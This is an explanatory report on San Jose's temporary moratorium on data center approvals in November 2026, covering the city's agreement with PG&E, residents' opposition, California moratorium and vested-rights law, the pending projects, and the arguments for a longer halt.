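# San Jose's temporary moratorium on data center projects (November 2026)

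## The November 2026 vote and what led to it

On 17 November 2026, the City Council of San Jose, California, placed a temporary moratorium on approving data center projects until it adopted new standards for them. The council planned to vote on the standards on 8 December. Menconi (2026), in *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium*, reported that the council acted amid growing public pressure.

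The pause applies to projects that still need the city's approval. The proposal, as Focal News described it in *San Jose Moves to Halt New Data Centers* (2026), would let the roughly 20 data centers already operating in San Jose continue as before.

Mayor Matt Mahan and four councilmembers had proposed the pause only five days before the vote. One of the four, David Cohen, had argued in June and again in August against stopping projects, and Mahan was still defending data center expansion in mid-October. Their change of position had much to do with timing and something to do with a concern among residents, which the city had only partly addressed over the summer.

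### What a data center is, and who approves one

A data center is a building full of computer servers that store and process data. Some of that work is for AI, but a lot of it is other computing for users such as banks and hospitals. Deputy City Manager Manuel Pineda explained in San José Spotlight's *Advocates worry San Jose will fast track data centers* that developers do not tell the city whether a data center is for AI. The council would therefore have had trouble pausing only AI data centers.

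San Jose defines "data center" more narrowly than people usually do. The city's planning web page, *Data Center and other Large Energy-Use Projects*, defines one as a facility that houses and processes data for off-site companies and whose main business is renting them server space. A building that uses as much electricity for its owner's own work, such as making computer chips, goes on a separate list of "large energy-use projects", usually those of 20 megawatts or more. That list includes Google's planned 250-megawatt research and development site in Alviso, a neighborhood at the city's northern edge. In San José Spotlight's *San Jose wants to set standards for data center development*, critics of the project say the blueprints have all the characteristics of a data center. San José Spotlight reported in August that Google denies planning one.

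A megawatt is a unit of electrical power, and a data center's megawatt figure is normally the most it can draw at one time. The Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* equates 369 megawatts with the needs of about 300,000 homes. By that measure, a 99-megawatt data center can draw as much as about 80,000 homes. Two of the three data centers on San Jose's list of approved projects have a maximum of 99 megawatts, and the third has a maximum of 91. The newest application, for a three-story, 516,000-square-foot building on Silver Creek Valley Road, also has a maximum of 99 megawatts.

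Several bodies have a say over a data center project. The City Council writes the rules and zones the land, but it does not normally vote on each project. A new data center needs a Special Use Permit, which the city decides case by case at a public hearing held by the planning director. Some older applications came in under other types of permit and took a different route. One of them, for a site on Alviso-Milpitas Road, went to the Planning Commission in March 2025, according to City of San José records. The commission, which reviews land-use matters for the city, also had the draft standards on its calendar for 18 November. If a project's backup generators are large enough, the California Energy Commission may take over the environmental review, which has to come before approval.

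The electricity comes from Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the private utility that runs the grid across much of northern California, not from any of these bodies. A permit is of little use without a grid connection, and San Jose's push for data centers started with the connections.

### The agreement with the utility

In July 2025, San Jose and PG&E signed an agreement to speed up grid connections for large power users, especially data centers. The City of San José's *Powering San José’s Tech Future* (2025), a blog post aimed at businesses, describes the agreement as the first of its kind between PG&E and a municipality and says it holds the utility to performance obligations. PG&E is to provide power and grid improvements for 12 large projects by 2030, according to Local News Matters. The utility also pays for six city staff positions to coordinate the projects and streamline their approval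 and construction.

San Jose saw an opportunity to attract data centers. Neighboring Santa Clara has more than 50, but officials there said in 2025 that they had been forced to turn new ones away because the local grid could not support them. San Jose had industrial land that was cheap by Bay Area standards, and two new transmission lines on the way would bring 2,000 megawatts to the South Bay and could triple the city's electrical capacity. The city expected each finished data center to bring in $3.4 million to $6.8 million a year in utility and property taxes, and it repeated PG&E's estimate that the new demand would lower customers' bills.

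One site moved ahead quickly. In November 2025 the council approved an exclusive negotiating agreement with the real estate company Prologis for 159 acres owned by the regional wastewater facility. Prologis wanted to build four buildings there, with more than a million square feet of data center space, close to burrowing owl habitat. Five months later Marcos Espinoza, president of the community group Alviso in Action, said that the city had not yet contacted any residents about the project. Erica Garaffo, who handles large power users in the City Manager's Office, replied, "There are currently no official plans to give input on." Opponents feared that by the time there were plans to comment on, the project would be too far along for comments to change it.

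### From the April protests to an order for standards

Opposition became public on 21 April 2026, when the council reviewed its plan to attract a dozen large power users and angry residents spoke against it one after another. Ellina Yin, who leads the civic engagement nonprofit Dreaming Collaborative, had organized a letter campaign and a petition with more than 800 signatures. She mostly asked for openness, with the facts on the public record instead of "non-binding promises of economic benefits".

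Five environmental groups asked for more than that in a joint letter sent the day before the meeting. The Sierra Club Loma Prieta Chapter's *Pause All Data Center Proposals to Allow for Community Outreach* (2026) asked the city to stop processing all data center proposals, and related planning work, until it had completed proper outreach. This was the year's earliest call for a pause, and it went well beyond asking the city to withhold final approvals.

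Garaffo responded to the April protests by saying that data centers get no "pre-approval or a fast-track for approval" and that each would go through environmental review and public hearings like any other development. That seems a fair description of the permit process. But some residents suspected a fast track, and the city itself had used the phrase when it advertised the PG&E agreement as a way to "fast-track electric service delivery". PG&E had also agreed to pay for six city staff to facilitate these same projects.

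The city next moved to write rules for data centers. A proposal by Mahan, Cohen and Councilmembers Peter Ortiz and Domingo Candelas appeared on the 27 May agenda of the council's Rules and Open Government Committee (copy in tldrgov's *Joint Meeting for the Rules and Open Government Committee*, 2026). The committee's five members (Cohen, Candelas, Rosemary Kamei, Bien Doan and Vice Mayor Pam Foley) adopted it unanimously on 10 June. They directed the city manager to draw up uniform standards for data centers on energy, water, air quality, backup generators, noise and greenhouse gases. They also called for a clear and consistent way to notify neighbors about new projects, and declared the city's support for state legislation for cleaner infrastructure, such as pipes for recycled water. Staff were to bring the finished standards to the full council in December.

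The four sponsors had written that they wanted a flexible framework to support both economic growth and responsible development. Dash Leeds, conservation coordinator at the Sierra Club chapter, worried that standards written by the city alone could "merely streamline the data center approval process" and again asked for a pause. Cohen opposed a pause at the June meeting, saying that data centers take years to come online and that it made little sense to "pause the process of working with people who are considering projects".

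### August: the city declines to stop

New York state and the small California city of Oakley had enacted moratoriums on data centers. San Jose Inside counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans on data centers that California governments had passed or proposed since June. In August, several speakers asked San Jose's Rules committee for an emergency moratorium.

The city had announced that stricter rules were coming in December but would keep accepting applications until then. In a letter to councilmembers, Alice Kaufman, policy and advocacy director of the environmental group Green Foothills, argued that this created "a perverse incentive for developers to rush" their applications in, so that the city would have to judge them under the old rules.

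City officials answered that permits take so long that no application submitted in August was likely to be approved before the standards were in place. San José Spotlight reported that Cohen also argued that an immediate moratorium could cause major economic disruption for uncertain benefit, and that the city was already asking developers to do most of what the standards would require. Kaufman replied that if a pause would hold up no projects, "then it shouldn't be a hardship to do it, right?"

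Cohen and the officials were right about the timing of new applications, judging by the city's own list of projects. The list gives filing and approval dates for three approved data centers. One took about 15 months, one 18 months, and the one on Alviso-Milpitas Road more than five years. Even if the Silver Creek Valley Road application, filed on 13 July 2026, took only 15 months, it would not be approved until the autumn of 2027.

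They were answering only half of the worry, though. Residents were also afraid of what was already in line, and some of that had been there a long time. The oldest pending application, for two four-story buildings on Orchard Parkway, dates from November 2022. Others date from 2024 and 2025. All six applications on the July list were still in environmental review, which suggests that none was on the point of approval that month, but the speed of new filings is no guide to when a four-year-old one will come up for a hearing. (Six is also the number to keep in mind when reading Focal News, which had "dozens" of data centers working their way through review. City staff had counted five in June, before the Silver Creek application came in.)

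Under a proposal before the committee, staff would reevaluate these older projects once the standards were in place and reopen any development agreement that did not meet them. Carolina Camarena, a spokesperson for the city manager's office, told San José Spotlight that the city would "maximize the number of projects" that the new rules cover. Her wording meant that a project or two could still not be covered, a possibility residents had repeatedly asked about.

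At the same meeting, the committee took up a second addition to the standards, community benefit requirements. These would require developers to provide payments or works for the public, such as money for affordable housing. When Mahan announced the proposal, he said San Jose could not "bury our heads in the sand" and push the industry to states with weaker environmental rules, but could not allow unfettered growth either. He wanted a blueprint for responsible development, which did not yet include a moratorium.

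On 18 August the council voted 9–2 to rezone the former IBM Almaden Research Center, 35 acres in the hills of south San Jose, as an industrial park, Local News Matters reported. Neighbors feared that the change would attract data centers and wanted the standards written first. Kamei and Pamela Campos voted no and asked for a postponement.

The next evening the city held its first listening session on the standards. "We are not here tonight to persuade you to be pro-data center," Mahan told the audience, according to KTVU's *San Jose residents push back on new AI data centers*. The speakers overwhelmingly opposed more data centers, raising concerns about the power grid, pollution near their children, and the water supply in a long drought. Several asked for a moratorium until the rules were final, and one said it "would reassure the community that you're listening". City officials gave no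 sign that they were considering one.

### From expansion to a pause

The outreach continued into the autumn. San Jose Inside's *City of San Jose invites residents to help regulate data center development* describes plans for small working groups and roundtables through September with residents, unions, environmental advocates and developers, followed by a final draft for the public in the fall. Despite this consultation, people rallied outside City Hall on Thursday 15 October to demand a halt to data center development, and hundreds of residents, faith leaders and youth activists attended a community meeting there that night. Gaines (2026), in *San Jose Mayor Mahan defends data center expansion as community expresses concerns*, reported that many called for a moratorium and that the mayor defended the expansion.

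Four weeks later, on the morning of 12 November, Mahan released a joint memo with Campos, Cohen, Ortiz and Candelas proposing that the city approve no data centers until the development standards and community benefit requirements were in place. In *San José Could Pause Data Center Approvals Until New Rules Take Effect* (2026), KQED expected the pause to last only a few weeks and described the measure as, in effect, a pledge by the city not to consider such projects in the meantime. Focal News called it an urgency ordinance, a local law that takes effect at once, which would be more binding than a pledge.

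Mahan gave his reason to KQED: "We want to make sure everyone is held to the same high standards." He also wanted the community to know that the city would not let anyone rush. Kaufman had made nearly the same argument in August. According to Focal News, Mahan also told reporters that the city had to act quickly because neither the state nor the federal government had set standards for the industry. His claim about the state is hard to reconcile with San Jose Inside's count of seven new California laws regulating data centers, though state laws may well leave out the local matters that San Jose wanted to cover.

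Cohen's objections had become easier to set aside since the summer, though they had not exactly been refuted. A moratorium passed in August would have lasted nearly four months, with the standards still unwritten and no certainty that the December date would hold. The one in the memo would last three weeks if the council kept to its schedule. The shorter period would reduce any disruption to developers, but also the protection for residents, since very little was likely to win approval in those three weeks anyway.

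The request had also narrowed. In April the environmental groups had asked for a stop to all processing, and in June Cohen had objected to breaking off work with people who were considering projects. The five signers of the November memo proposed withholding only approvals. Opposing a freeze on processing is consistent with supporting a short hold on approvals, and Cohen may have seen it that way. But his August warning was about an immediate moratorium in general, and he did change his position on that.

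Mahan saw the pause and the expansion as compatible. On the day of the memo, he was still talking about companies that want to build in San Jose, and said they would have to pay extra to lower residents' energy rates and contribute money for affordable housing. He never adopted the demand to keep data centers out. Campos came to support the pause differently, having voted in August to wait on the Almaden site.

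Tech companies, developers and labor unions, as well as residents, had been pressing the city, each asking for regulations or approvals that suited them. KQED's *San José Council to Vote on Controversial Data Center Rules* (2026) reviewed San Jose's lobbying records and found that data centers and large energy developments were the most-discussed topic in lobbyists' meetings with city officials in the second half of 2026. Because the pause would end when the standards were adopted, both sides had the same deadline, and developers had a reason to want the standards passed on time.

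The five signers were one vote short of a majority on the eleven-member council, and they got the votes they needed on 17 November. On 7 December, the day before the council was to consider the standards, KQED reported that city leaders were poised to approve them.

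## What the pause does in law and which projects it stops

News reports leave the legal form of the pause unclear. KQED described the proposal as in effect a pledge, while Focal News called it an urgency ordinance. Menconi, who covered the vote itself, wrote that the council had "enacted" a temporary ban. That word is weak evidence of an ordinance, because councils enact ordinances but reporters use the term loosely.

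The difference between a pledge and an urgency ordinance matters because the planning director, not the council, decides most data center applications. A pledge would leave the zoning code unchanged. The council would be relying on the director to schedule no hearings, and six councilmembers could drop the pledge at any meeting. A developer whose environmental review was finished could also hold the city to the deadlines in California's Permit Streamlining Act. An urgency ordinance would temporarily change the code, so the director could not lawfully grant the permit.

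A pledge of the kind KQED described would end when the council adopts the standards, however long that takes, whereas an urgency ordinance on land use has an expiry date under state law. The sponsors tied the pause to the adoption of the standards rather than to a date, which is some evidence that it is a pledge. The five days between their memo and the vote are not evidence either way, because a council can also pass a time-limited moratorium quickly. San Diego's council passed a 45-day moratorium in October, about a week after a developer floated the project that prompted it, according to KESQ's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026).

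### What state law requires of a moratorium

If the pause is an ordinance, it has to meet section 65858 of the California Government Code, which covers cities with their own charters, such as San Jose. The section lets a city prohibit a land use for a limited time, without the hearings a zoning change normally needs, if the use may conflict with new zoning rules the city is studying. The standards fit that description.

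The council must first find, and state in the ordinance, that there is a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and that approving more permits would bring the threat about. When Fresno residents asked for an immediate ban, a representative of the city attorney's office told that city's council that an emergency ordinance needs an imminent threat, "not undefined potential activity", The Business Journal reported. Fresno's council did not adopt an emergency ordinance.

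California's courts have ruled similarly. In *California Charter Schools Association v. City of Huntington Park* (2019), an appeals court struck down a moratorium on new charter schools because the inquiries from schools that the city cited were not an immediate threat.

San Jose was in a stronger position than either city because it had applications on file for named sites. But a developer's lawyer would surely quote its officials' August statements about how slowly new applications move. The city could reply that some of the pending applications were years old.

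The ordinance then needs a four-fifths vote of the council, which in San Jose means nine of eleven members. The five sponsors would have needed four more votes instead of one, and any three members could have blocked the ordinance.

An ordinance passed on these terms lasts 45 days. Counting from 17 November, San Jose's would lapse on 1 January 2027. Ten days before that, the council would have to issue a written report on what it had done about the problem. It could also extend the ordinance, after public notice and a hearing, and again with nine votes. There are two ways to do this:

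- If the council first acted without a public hearing, it can extend the ordinance by 10 months and 15 days, and then by one more year.
- If it gave notice and held a hearing before the first vote, it can extend the ordinance once, by 22 months and 15 days.

Both total two years, so a San Jose ordinance could last until 16 November 2028 at the latest. After that, the city could not impose another moratorium for the same reasons. It would need to have adopted permanent rules by then or identify a new threat.

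### The tobacco precedent

A year earlier, on 4 November 2025, the San Jose council had imposed a 45-day moratorium of the same kind on new tobacco shops. Shortly before it expired, the council voted unanimously to extend it from 19 December 2025 to 3 November 2027, according to Briefly's *San Jose extends ban on new tobacco retailers until November 2027*, a summary of a Mercury News story. The extension lasts 22 months and 15 days, the maximum under the single-extension route.

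The council could point to a specific harm because a county health assessment had found that tobacco retailers were more than twice as dense in East San Jose as in the rest of the county. Chris Burton, the city's planning director, wrote in a memo that the extra time would let the city "strengthen" its laws, crack down on illegal operations and "close legal loopholes". The city deferred new applications but still let existing shops renew their permits.

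Within six weeks, the 45-day tobacco pause had become a two-year one. That precedent could worry developers and encourage the residents who wanted a longer halt on data centers. But in December 2025 the city needed more time because it was still reexamining its tobacco rules. In November 2026 it had been working on the data center standards since June, and the vote on them was three weeks away. If the council adopts the standards on schedule, it will have little reason to extend the pause. If it rejects them or sends them back to staff, it will have until 1 January to find nine votes for an extension, assuming the pause is an ordinance.

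Even if the council adopts the standards on 8 December, there could be a gap between the end of the pause and the date the standards take effect. An ordinary California ordinance needs a second vote at a later meeting and takes effect 30 days after that. Standards passed this way would not take effect until mid-January, about two weeks after a 45-day pause had expired. A pledge that ended with the vote on the standards would leave a gap of at least a month. Focal News' *San Jose Residents March for Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that the new standards would take effect immediately, which would avoid a gap. The council could do this by adopting them as a policy or as another urgency measure.

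### Refusing to approve and refusing to process

The environmental groups that wrote to the city in April wanted it to stop processing data center proposals altogether. A section 65858 ordinance probably could not have done that. The section allows a city to prohibit uses of land, and in *Building Industry Legal Defense Foundation v. Superior Court* (1999) a California appeals court held that processing an application is not a use. A city can therefore withhold approvals during a moratorium, but its staff must keep accepting and reviewing applications.

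Other cities have still gone further. Oakley's 45-day moratorium barred the city from accepting or processing applications, according to Water News Network's *Bay Area City Becomes First To Ban Data Centers*. Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, stopped processing even the applications it already had, according to City Council Transcripts (2026). Developers could use the 1999 ruling to challenge either city's action. However, a lawsuit can easily take longer than 45 days, so a developer has little reason to sue over a moratorium that short unless the city extends it.

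The November memo in San Jose proposed withholding only approvals, which is the mildest form of pause and the most legally secure. City staff can keep checking plans, and developers' consultants can keep writing environmental reports. A project that was still a year away from its hearing as of 17 November would lose almost nothing. One due for a hearing in late November would lose a few weeks and, more importantly, would become subject to the standards.

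San Jose has more freedom over the wastewater facility's land that Prologis wants to build on, because the city is deciding whether to do business with the company as well as whether to give it a permit. It can let negotiations lapse without finding an immediate threat, though it has to respect the negotiating agreement it signed in 2025.

### The projects in line

As of July, the City of San José listed six data center applications under review. Together they would add about 2.3 million square feet.

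| Site | Date filed | Planned data center | Also on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2549 Orchard Parkway | 15 November 2022 | Two four-story buildings, 630,000 sq ft | Substation and switching station |
| 300 South 1st Street | 17 October 2024 | Seven stories, 238,000 sq ft | 1,164 homes in three towers |
| 323 Terraine Street | 9 April 2025 | Seven stories, 240,000 sq ft (one of two options) | 345 homes |
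| 350 West Trimble | 30 June 2025 | One building, 206,250 sq ft | Substation and 21 generators |
| 180 Park Avenue | 12 August 2025 | Eleven stories, 457,125 sq ft (one of two options) | 391 homes and a museum expansion |
| 5977 Silver Creek Valley Road | 13 July 2026 | Three stories, 516,000 sq ft, 99 MW | Substation |

The list gives a maximum load only for Silver Creek Valley Road. The filing dates may not show when a project first reached the city. West Trimble's file number begins with 23, which suggests that the city first received the project in 2023 and that the 2025 date belongs to a later submission.

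The pause most clearly stops these six projects. For two of them, at Terraine Street and Park Avenue, the developers have each asked the city to allow two alternatives, one without a data center. The pause would not obviously prevent the city from approving that alternative.

The pause also does not bind the state. The California Energy Commission's *San José Data Center 04 Notice of Preparation of an EIR* announces a full environmental impact report for the Orchard Parkway project. The commission is also considering whether to exempt West Trimble's backup power plant from its licensing. It can continue both reviews during the pause.

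Three of the six projects include housing, which California law protects from moratoria. To extend a section 65858 ordinance over a project that is at least one-third apartments, a city must make stricter findings, backed by evidence, that approving the housing would harm public health or safety and that there is no other feasible way to avoid the harm. The apartment tower at Park Avenue would take up about 41% of the combined floor space of the tower, the data center and the museum expansion. The rule would not affect a 45-day pause, but for a two-year pause San Jose would have to make those findings about the 391-home tower or exempt the project.

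The city also listed three approved data centers: three buildings on Great Oaks (January 2017), two buildings around Fortune Drive (May 2023), and the site on Alviso-Milpitas Road (April 2025). Their maximum loads total 289 megawatts. The pause does not affect these approvals, and other agencies were still issuing permits for one of the data centers in 2026. CEQAnet's *San Jose Data Center* (2026), an entry in the state's database of environmental notices, records that in May the regional air district let Microsoft install two diesel fire pumps and a backup generator at the Alviso-Milpitas Road site.

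In June, Garaffo, of the City Manager's Office, told Local News Matters that six data centers were under construction, which does not match the three approvals. Garaffo may have been counting buildings. The three permits cover seven buildings, and the oldest could well have been finished by then.

Focal News may have gotten its figure of "dozens" of projects in review by counting the city's data centers at every stage, most of them already operating. The figure may also have come from requests for electricity. GovTech reported that PG&E had received applications for 7.2 gigawatts of new data center load across its territory, most of it in the San Jose area. At 99 megawatts each, that would be more than 70 data centers. But applications to a utility for power are separate from applications to a city for permits, and developers sometimes request power at several sites when they mean to build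 on one.

### When a developer is safe from new rules

Kaufman, of Green Foothills, and Linda Hutchins-Knowles, co-founder of Mothers Out Front Silicon Valley, both feared a rush to file under the old rules. Hutchins-Knowles asked for a moratorium for this reason. "We don't want to grandfather in any projects," she said in an interview that Local News Matters carried.

Under California law, however, filing an application does not normally lock in the rules. A developer gains a vested right, the right to finish a project under the old rules, unusually late. It must first hold a building permit, or something very close to one, and have done substantial work in good faith, relying on that permit. The leading case is *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. Avco had graded its land in Orange County and spent more than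 $2 million on it when a new coastal law took effect, but it lost because it did not yet have building permits.

By that test, none of the six pending projects has a vested right. The city can apply the standards to all of them, including the one from 2022, if it adopts the standards before approving the projects. Rushing to file in July or August only gave a developer an earlier place in line.

Kaufman's fear was still reasonable, because the council can exempt pending applications even if the courts don't require it to. Cities often do this when they change their rules, and nobody can be certain that San Jose won't until the council adopts the standards. Under the committee's August proposal, however, staff would reevaluate projects in the pipeline. Focal News wrote in December that the standards would apply to "future projects", which could mean projects not yet approved or projects not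 yet filed. The standards would cover the Orchard Parkway project, whose application is four years old, only under the first reading.

Two kinds of project can get protection earlier. The first kind has a development agreement, a contract with the city that freezes the rules for its site. The city can ask to reopen such an agreement, as the August proposal intended, but under state law it generally cannot change one without the developer's consent.

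The second kind is mostly residential projects, whose developers can file a preliminary application that locks in the city's rules as of that day. At South 1st Street, the 1,164 homes would surely take up far more space than the 238,000-square-foot data center beside them. If the developer has filed a preliminary application and the project qualifies, the developer could argue that standards adopted in December 2026 don't apply to it. That may be a better way to avoid the standards than rushing to file for a stand-alone data center.

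### What got through before the pause

The application for Silver Creek Valley Road is weak evidence of the rush that Kaufman was worried about. The developer filed on 13 July, 33 days after the committee ordered the standards, but it is hard to design a 516,000-square-foot building with its own substation in that time, so the plans were probably well advanced by June. The developer may have filed sooner because of the order, or the order may have had no effect. This was also the only new data center application on the July list in eleven months.

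On 8 July, four weeks after the committee's order, the planning director approved a less conspicuous project, a data center at 300 Holger Way in the north of the city. The City of San José's *Special Use Permit* allows Holger Technology Partners to convert a research building of about 97,800 square feet. The city's *Statement of Exemption* lists the data center's size as 20 megawatts, which by Seattle's measure is about what 16,000 homes need.

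The project moved quickly because the city found it exempt from environmental review. California exempts some projects on built-up city sites of no more than five acres, and this site is 4.86 acres. City staff also had to conclude that the project would have no significant effect on traffic, noise, air quality or water quality. They reasoned that nothing outside the building would change and that fewer people would work there than before. The exemption requires that utilities be able to serve the site, but the servers' electricity use is not otherwise one of the tests.

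The file number dates from 2025, and a sign about the project went up on the site on 30 January 2026, so the process took between six and eighteen months. Even at that speed, a conversion filed in August would have missed the December vote, so the Holger Way approval is consistent with what city officials said about new applications. But it supports the residents' concern about projects already under review, because the city approved this one under the old rules after deciding that those rules were not enough.

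The city's July list includes the Silver Creek Valley Road application of 13 July but not the Holger Way permit of 8 July. Anyone relying on the list would have missed that permit. The city's June count of five projects in review also seems to have left it out, since the list accounts for all five without it. The city does warn that the list may not reflect a project's current status. It had notified owners and tenants within 500 feet of Holger Way, a small area given the citywide debate over data centers. The state posted notice of the exemption on 16 July, according to CEQAnet's *SP25-029 and ER25-243 300 Holger Way Data Center Project* (2026). Opponents normally have 35 days from such a notice to sue, so their time had run out well before the council voted for the pause.

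The standards could still apply to the Holger Way project. Its permit covers data racks and other interior work, but not backup generators or mechanical equipment. Twenty megawatts of servers give off twenty megawatts of heat, so the developer will probably need further approvals unless the building already has a great deal of cooling. The permit also expires after two years if neither construction nor the new use has begun. Under the *Avco* rule, a Special Use Permit alone gives no vested right, so the council could apply the standards to the project unless the developer has already obtained a building permit and done substantial work. Nobody on the council seems to have proposed that.

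Whether the pause delays the Holger Way project depends on the legal form it takes. A section 65858 ordinance can stop building permits as well as use permits, if the council writes it to cover both. A pledge not to consider new projects would not affect a project that has already had its hearing.

### Google's 250 megawatts in Alviso

Google's project in Alviso, the largest in dispute, may fall outside the pause because the city lists it as a large energy-use project. On 6 March 2026, the city received the project's application to demolish a warehouse at 5087 Disk Drive and build up to three research and development buildings with about 482,790 square feet of space.

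Masheika Allgood, who researches data centers and AI ethics, told San José Spotlight that the city was approving what would be the largest data center in the Bay Area while calling it something else, but Google denies planning a data center.

The power figures partly support the critics. Google's site would have about 520 watts of electrical capacity per square foot of building. The three approved data centers have maximum loads of 170 to 250 watts per square foot, and Silver Creek Valley Road would have about 190. Ordinary offices and laboratories use far less than any of these. The comparison is rough, because a substation's capacity can exceed what the buildings will ever draw, and Google may want room to grow. A laboratory that tests AI hardware could also use an enormous amount of power. Still, the buildings will probably contain many computers.

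That does not make the project a data center under the city's definition, which depends on whether the company rents its servers out. The demand on the grid would be the same either way. The definition is also hard to apply to cloud companies, which use their servers for their own products and rent them out as well. Microsoft is one such company, and the city lists its site on Alviso-Milpitas Road as a data center.

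The label can affect how the city approves a project. According to the city's web page, both kinds of project need a Special Use Permit, but Google has applied for a Site Development Permit, which mainly covers buildings and layout. The developer of the only large energy-use project on the city's approved list, a 49-megawatt research site on Rue Ferrari, also applied for a Site Development Permit. That developer filed on 10 September 2025 to change the plans for an existing warehouse and received approval on 10 December. At that speed, the city could have approved an application filed in August before the December vote on the standards.

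The standards should close most of this gap. At the August listening session, city officials presented them as rules for data centers and for large energy projects of 20 megawatts or more, according to Govly's *CMO Data Centers and Large Energy Projects* (2026). KQED described the same scope in November. Google's 250-megawatt project would have to comply however the city classifies it, provided that the council adopts the standards with that scope before the city approves the project.

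The pause appears narrower than the planned standards, which would also cover large energy-use projects. KQED and Focal News both described a halt to data center approvals, and neither mentioned large energy-use projects. If those accounts are complete, the planning director could have approved Google's application on 18 November under the old rules. Approval was unlikely, because the project was still in environmental review in July and its new buildings make it a much bigger job than Rue Ferrari. But the council could have ruled it out by including large energy-use projects in the pause.

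## The case for a longer halt or a ban

Many critics of the pause mainly wanted it to last longer than three weeks, and wanted it to cover large energy-use projects such as Google's as well as data centers. The most organized of them belong to People Over Data Centers, a coalition that has held town halls in districts across the city. Silicon Valley Youth Climate Action, a youth-led nonprofit, leads the coalition, which also includes Mothers Out Front and Alviso in Action, according to *San Jose Residents Say No to Datacenters* (2026), a story in Santa Clara University's student newspaper, The Santa Clara.

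Hutchins-Knowles, of Mothers Out Front, had asked for a moratorium in August, but she told the newspaper that the November moratorium was too short for the city to study the projects' combined effects, consult residents widely or strengthen the standards. "So, they're just making it look like they're listening," she said.

### Three different demands

People in San Jose use the word "moratorium" for halts that would end at very different times.

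The shortest of the proposed halts would last until the city has standards. In August, Green Foothills' *Ask San Jose to Pause New Data Centers* called for the city to stop accepting and processing applications until the council approved standards. The council's pause came three months later and meets most of that request, although city staff can still process applications. By December, Silicon Valley Youth Climate Action wanted a moratorium "until much stronger standards are put into place", Mani, an organizer with the group, told reporters, according to Focal News. That halt would have no obvious end, because people could disagree indefinitely about whether the standards were strong enough.

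Others want a halt until a study of the cumulative health effects of several facilities in one area is complete. According to Focal News' *San José Council to Vote on Data Center Rules After Intense Lobbying* (2026), they want the halt to cover both data centers and large energy projects. Such a halt would have a clear end point, but it would probably last a year or more.

A permanent ban has the fewest named advocates. KQED has reported on residents who want to ban data centers, and speakers at the August listening session overwhelmingly opposed any more of them. But organized groups have mostly asked for less. In an April letter to the council, published by the Sierra Club Loma Prieta Chapter, five groups wanted residents to have "the right to say no to data centers", by which they meant a real chance of getting risky projects rejected. In March 2025, four groups opposed building on the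 159 acres by the wastewater facility, but wrote in Sierra Club's *San José Municipal Electrical Utility Exploration* (2025) that the city should look at converting existing development if it wanted data centers in that area.

A ban would need fewer votes than a long moratorium. The council would need nine votes to halt approvals by ordinance while it waited for a study. Six members could pass a ban after the usual hearings, because it would be an ordinary change to the zoning code. Neither measure would stop a project that already had a vested right.

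### The argument for waiting

A data center can operate for decades, and once its developer has a vested right, the city generally cannot make it meet new development rules. Davina Hurt, director of government ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, said that decisions about data centers "will shape cities for decades and are hard to reverse", Focal News reported. Hurt was arguing for openness rather than a halt, but the critics' case depends on the same point. Waiting a year would lose the city a year of taxes from projects that turn out to be harmless, but neighbors may have to live with a harmful project for thirty years if the city approves it.

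This is the strongest part of the case, and it is mostly factual. It applies more to a data center's location and size than to its operation, because the city and the regional air district can later tighten some operating rules, such as those on noise or generator testing, but cannot move the building.

Critics also object that the city reviews data centers one project at a time. Garaffo, of the City Manager's Office, offered this as reassurance in April, promising that officials would review every proposal "project by project", San José Spotlight reported. Deborah York, who lives in Alviso, considers it a flaw in the process. She wants the city to study all the projects planned for Alviso together before it adds 1.2 gigawatts there, enough for almost a million homes by Seattle's measure. "Add them together, then study that number, not all these projects separately," she told The Santa Clara.

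California law partly addresses her concern. An environmental impact report has to cover a project's effects together with those of past, present and probable future projects nearby. But each developer's report does this separately, using the projects known at the time, and ten reports in a row could each conclude that their own project adds too little to matter.

A project that the city finds exempt has no such report. In April the five groups asked for a thorough environmental review of every project, whether or not the state required one. Eleven weeks later, the planning director approved the Holger Way data center as exempt. The project converts an existing building, which is close to what environmental groups had recommended in 2025. Converting a building saves open land but also makes it easier for a project to avoid review.

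Critics also argue that some neighborhoods already have more than their share of pollution. Angelina Cayabyab, a resident who used to work for the Bay Area Air District, told San José Spotlight that industrial development had already heavily affected Alviso. Scientists can test that claim, but deciding whether the city should therefore protect Alviso more than other places also requires a judgment about fairness.

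Some residents suspect that developers choose neighborhoods that will not fight back. Aaron Cantu said on KQED that a woman in south San Jose believed this about her neighborhood. This is hard to prove, because cheap industrial land and access to power lines would attract developers anyway, and three of the six applications on the July list are for sites in or near downtown where the developers also plan apartments. But a neighborhood can end up with an unfair share of the pollution even if nobody intended it.

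The rest of the argument is about trust, since someone who trusted the council could accept the December standards and ask for better ones next year. Marcos Espinoza, of Alviso in Action, believes the city is writing the standards to make approval easier for the companies. York called the process "a show". When the Rules committee ordered the standards, Ellina Yin of the Dreaming Collaborative told San José Spotlight, "It's hard to trust without details, and we haven't been provided any concrete details."

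Supporters of a longer halt or a ban have some grounds for suspicion, though none of them can show what city officials intended. The city agreed to negotiate exclusively with Prologis before it contacted residents, and PG&E pays for city staff who coordinate the projects. The number of projects was also unclear. The April letter put it at 34, while KTVU counted 11 in August that were under consideration or going through approval.

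The number of data centers under review may also have been rising. The Santa Clara reported ten in early December, compared with six on the city's July list. If both counts used the same categories, developers filed about four applications in less than five months, after one in the previous eleven months. That would fit the rush that Kaufman, of Green Foothills, had predicted. Her group had also warned in August about two newly announced projects, one of them beside Coyote Creek.

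### The proposed health study

Advocates have described the cumulative health study only in outline. Researchers would presumably list the existing and planned pollution sources in an area such as Alviso, model how much pollution reaches people's homes, and compare the total with health limits. Backup generators are a good reason to study all the sites together, because a blackout could start every data center's generators at once and neighbors would breathe the combined exhaust.

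Some critics want information about more than air quality. Masheika Allgood, the data center researcher, said nobody had studied which chemicals data centers discharge or whether San Jose's wastewater plant can remove them. The city does not currently know whether a data center is for AI. Cayabyab wanted developers to disclose this because she thinks it affects a data center's water use, its discharges and how much its generators run.

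The researchers would have to decide which projects to count. Google's and Microsoft's sites in Alviso total less than 350 megawatts, so York's 1.2 gigawatts must include a lot of capacity from projects at an earlier stage, perhaps the four buildings that Prologis wants. Leaving those projects out would miss much of what worries York, but the researchers could include them only by guessing the number and type of generators.

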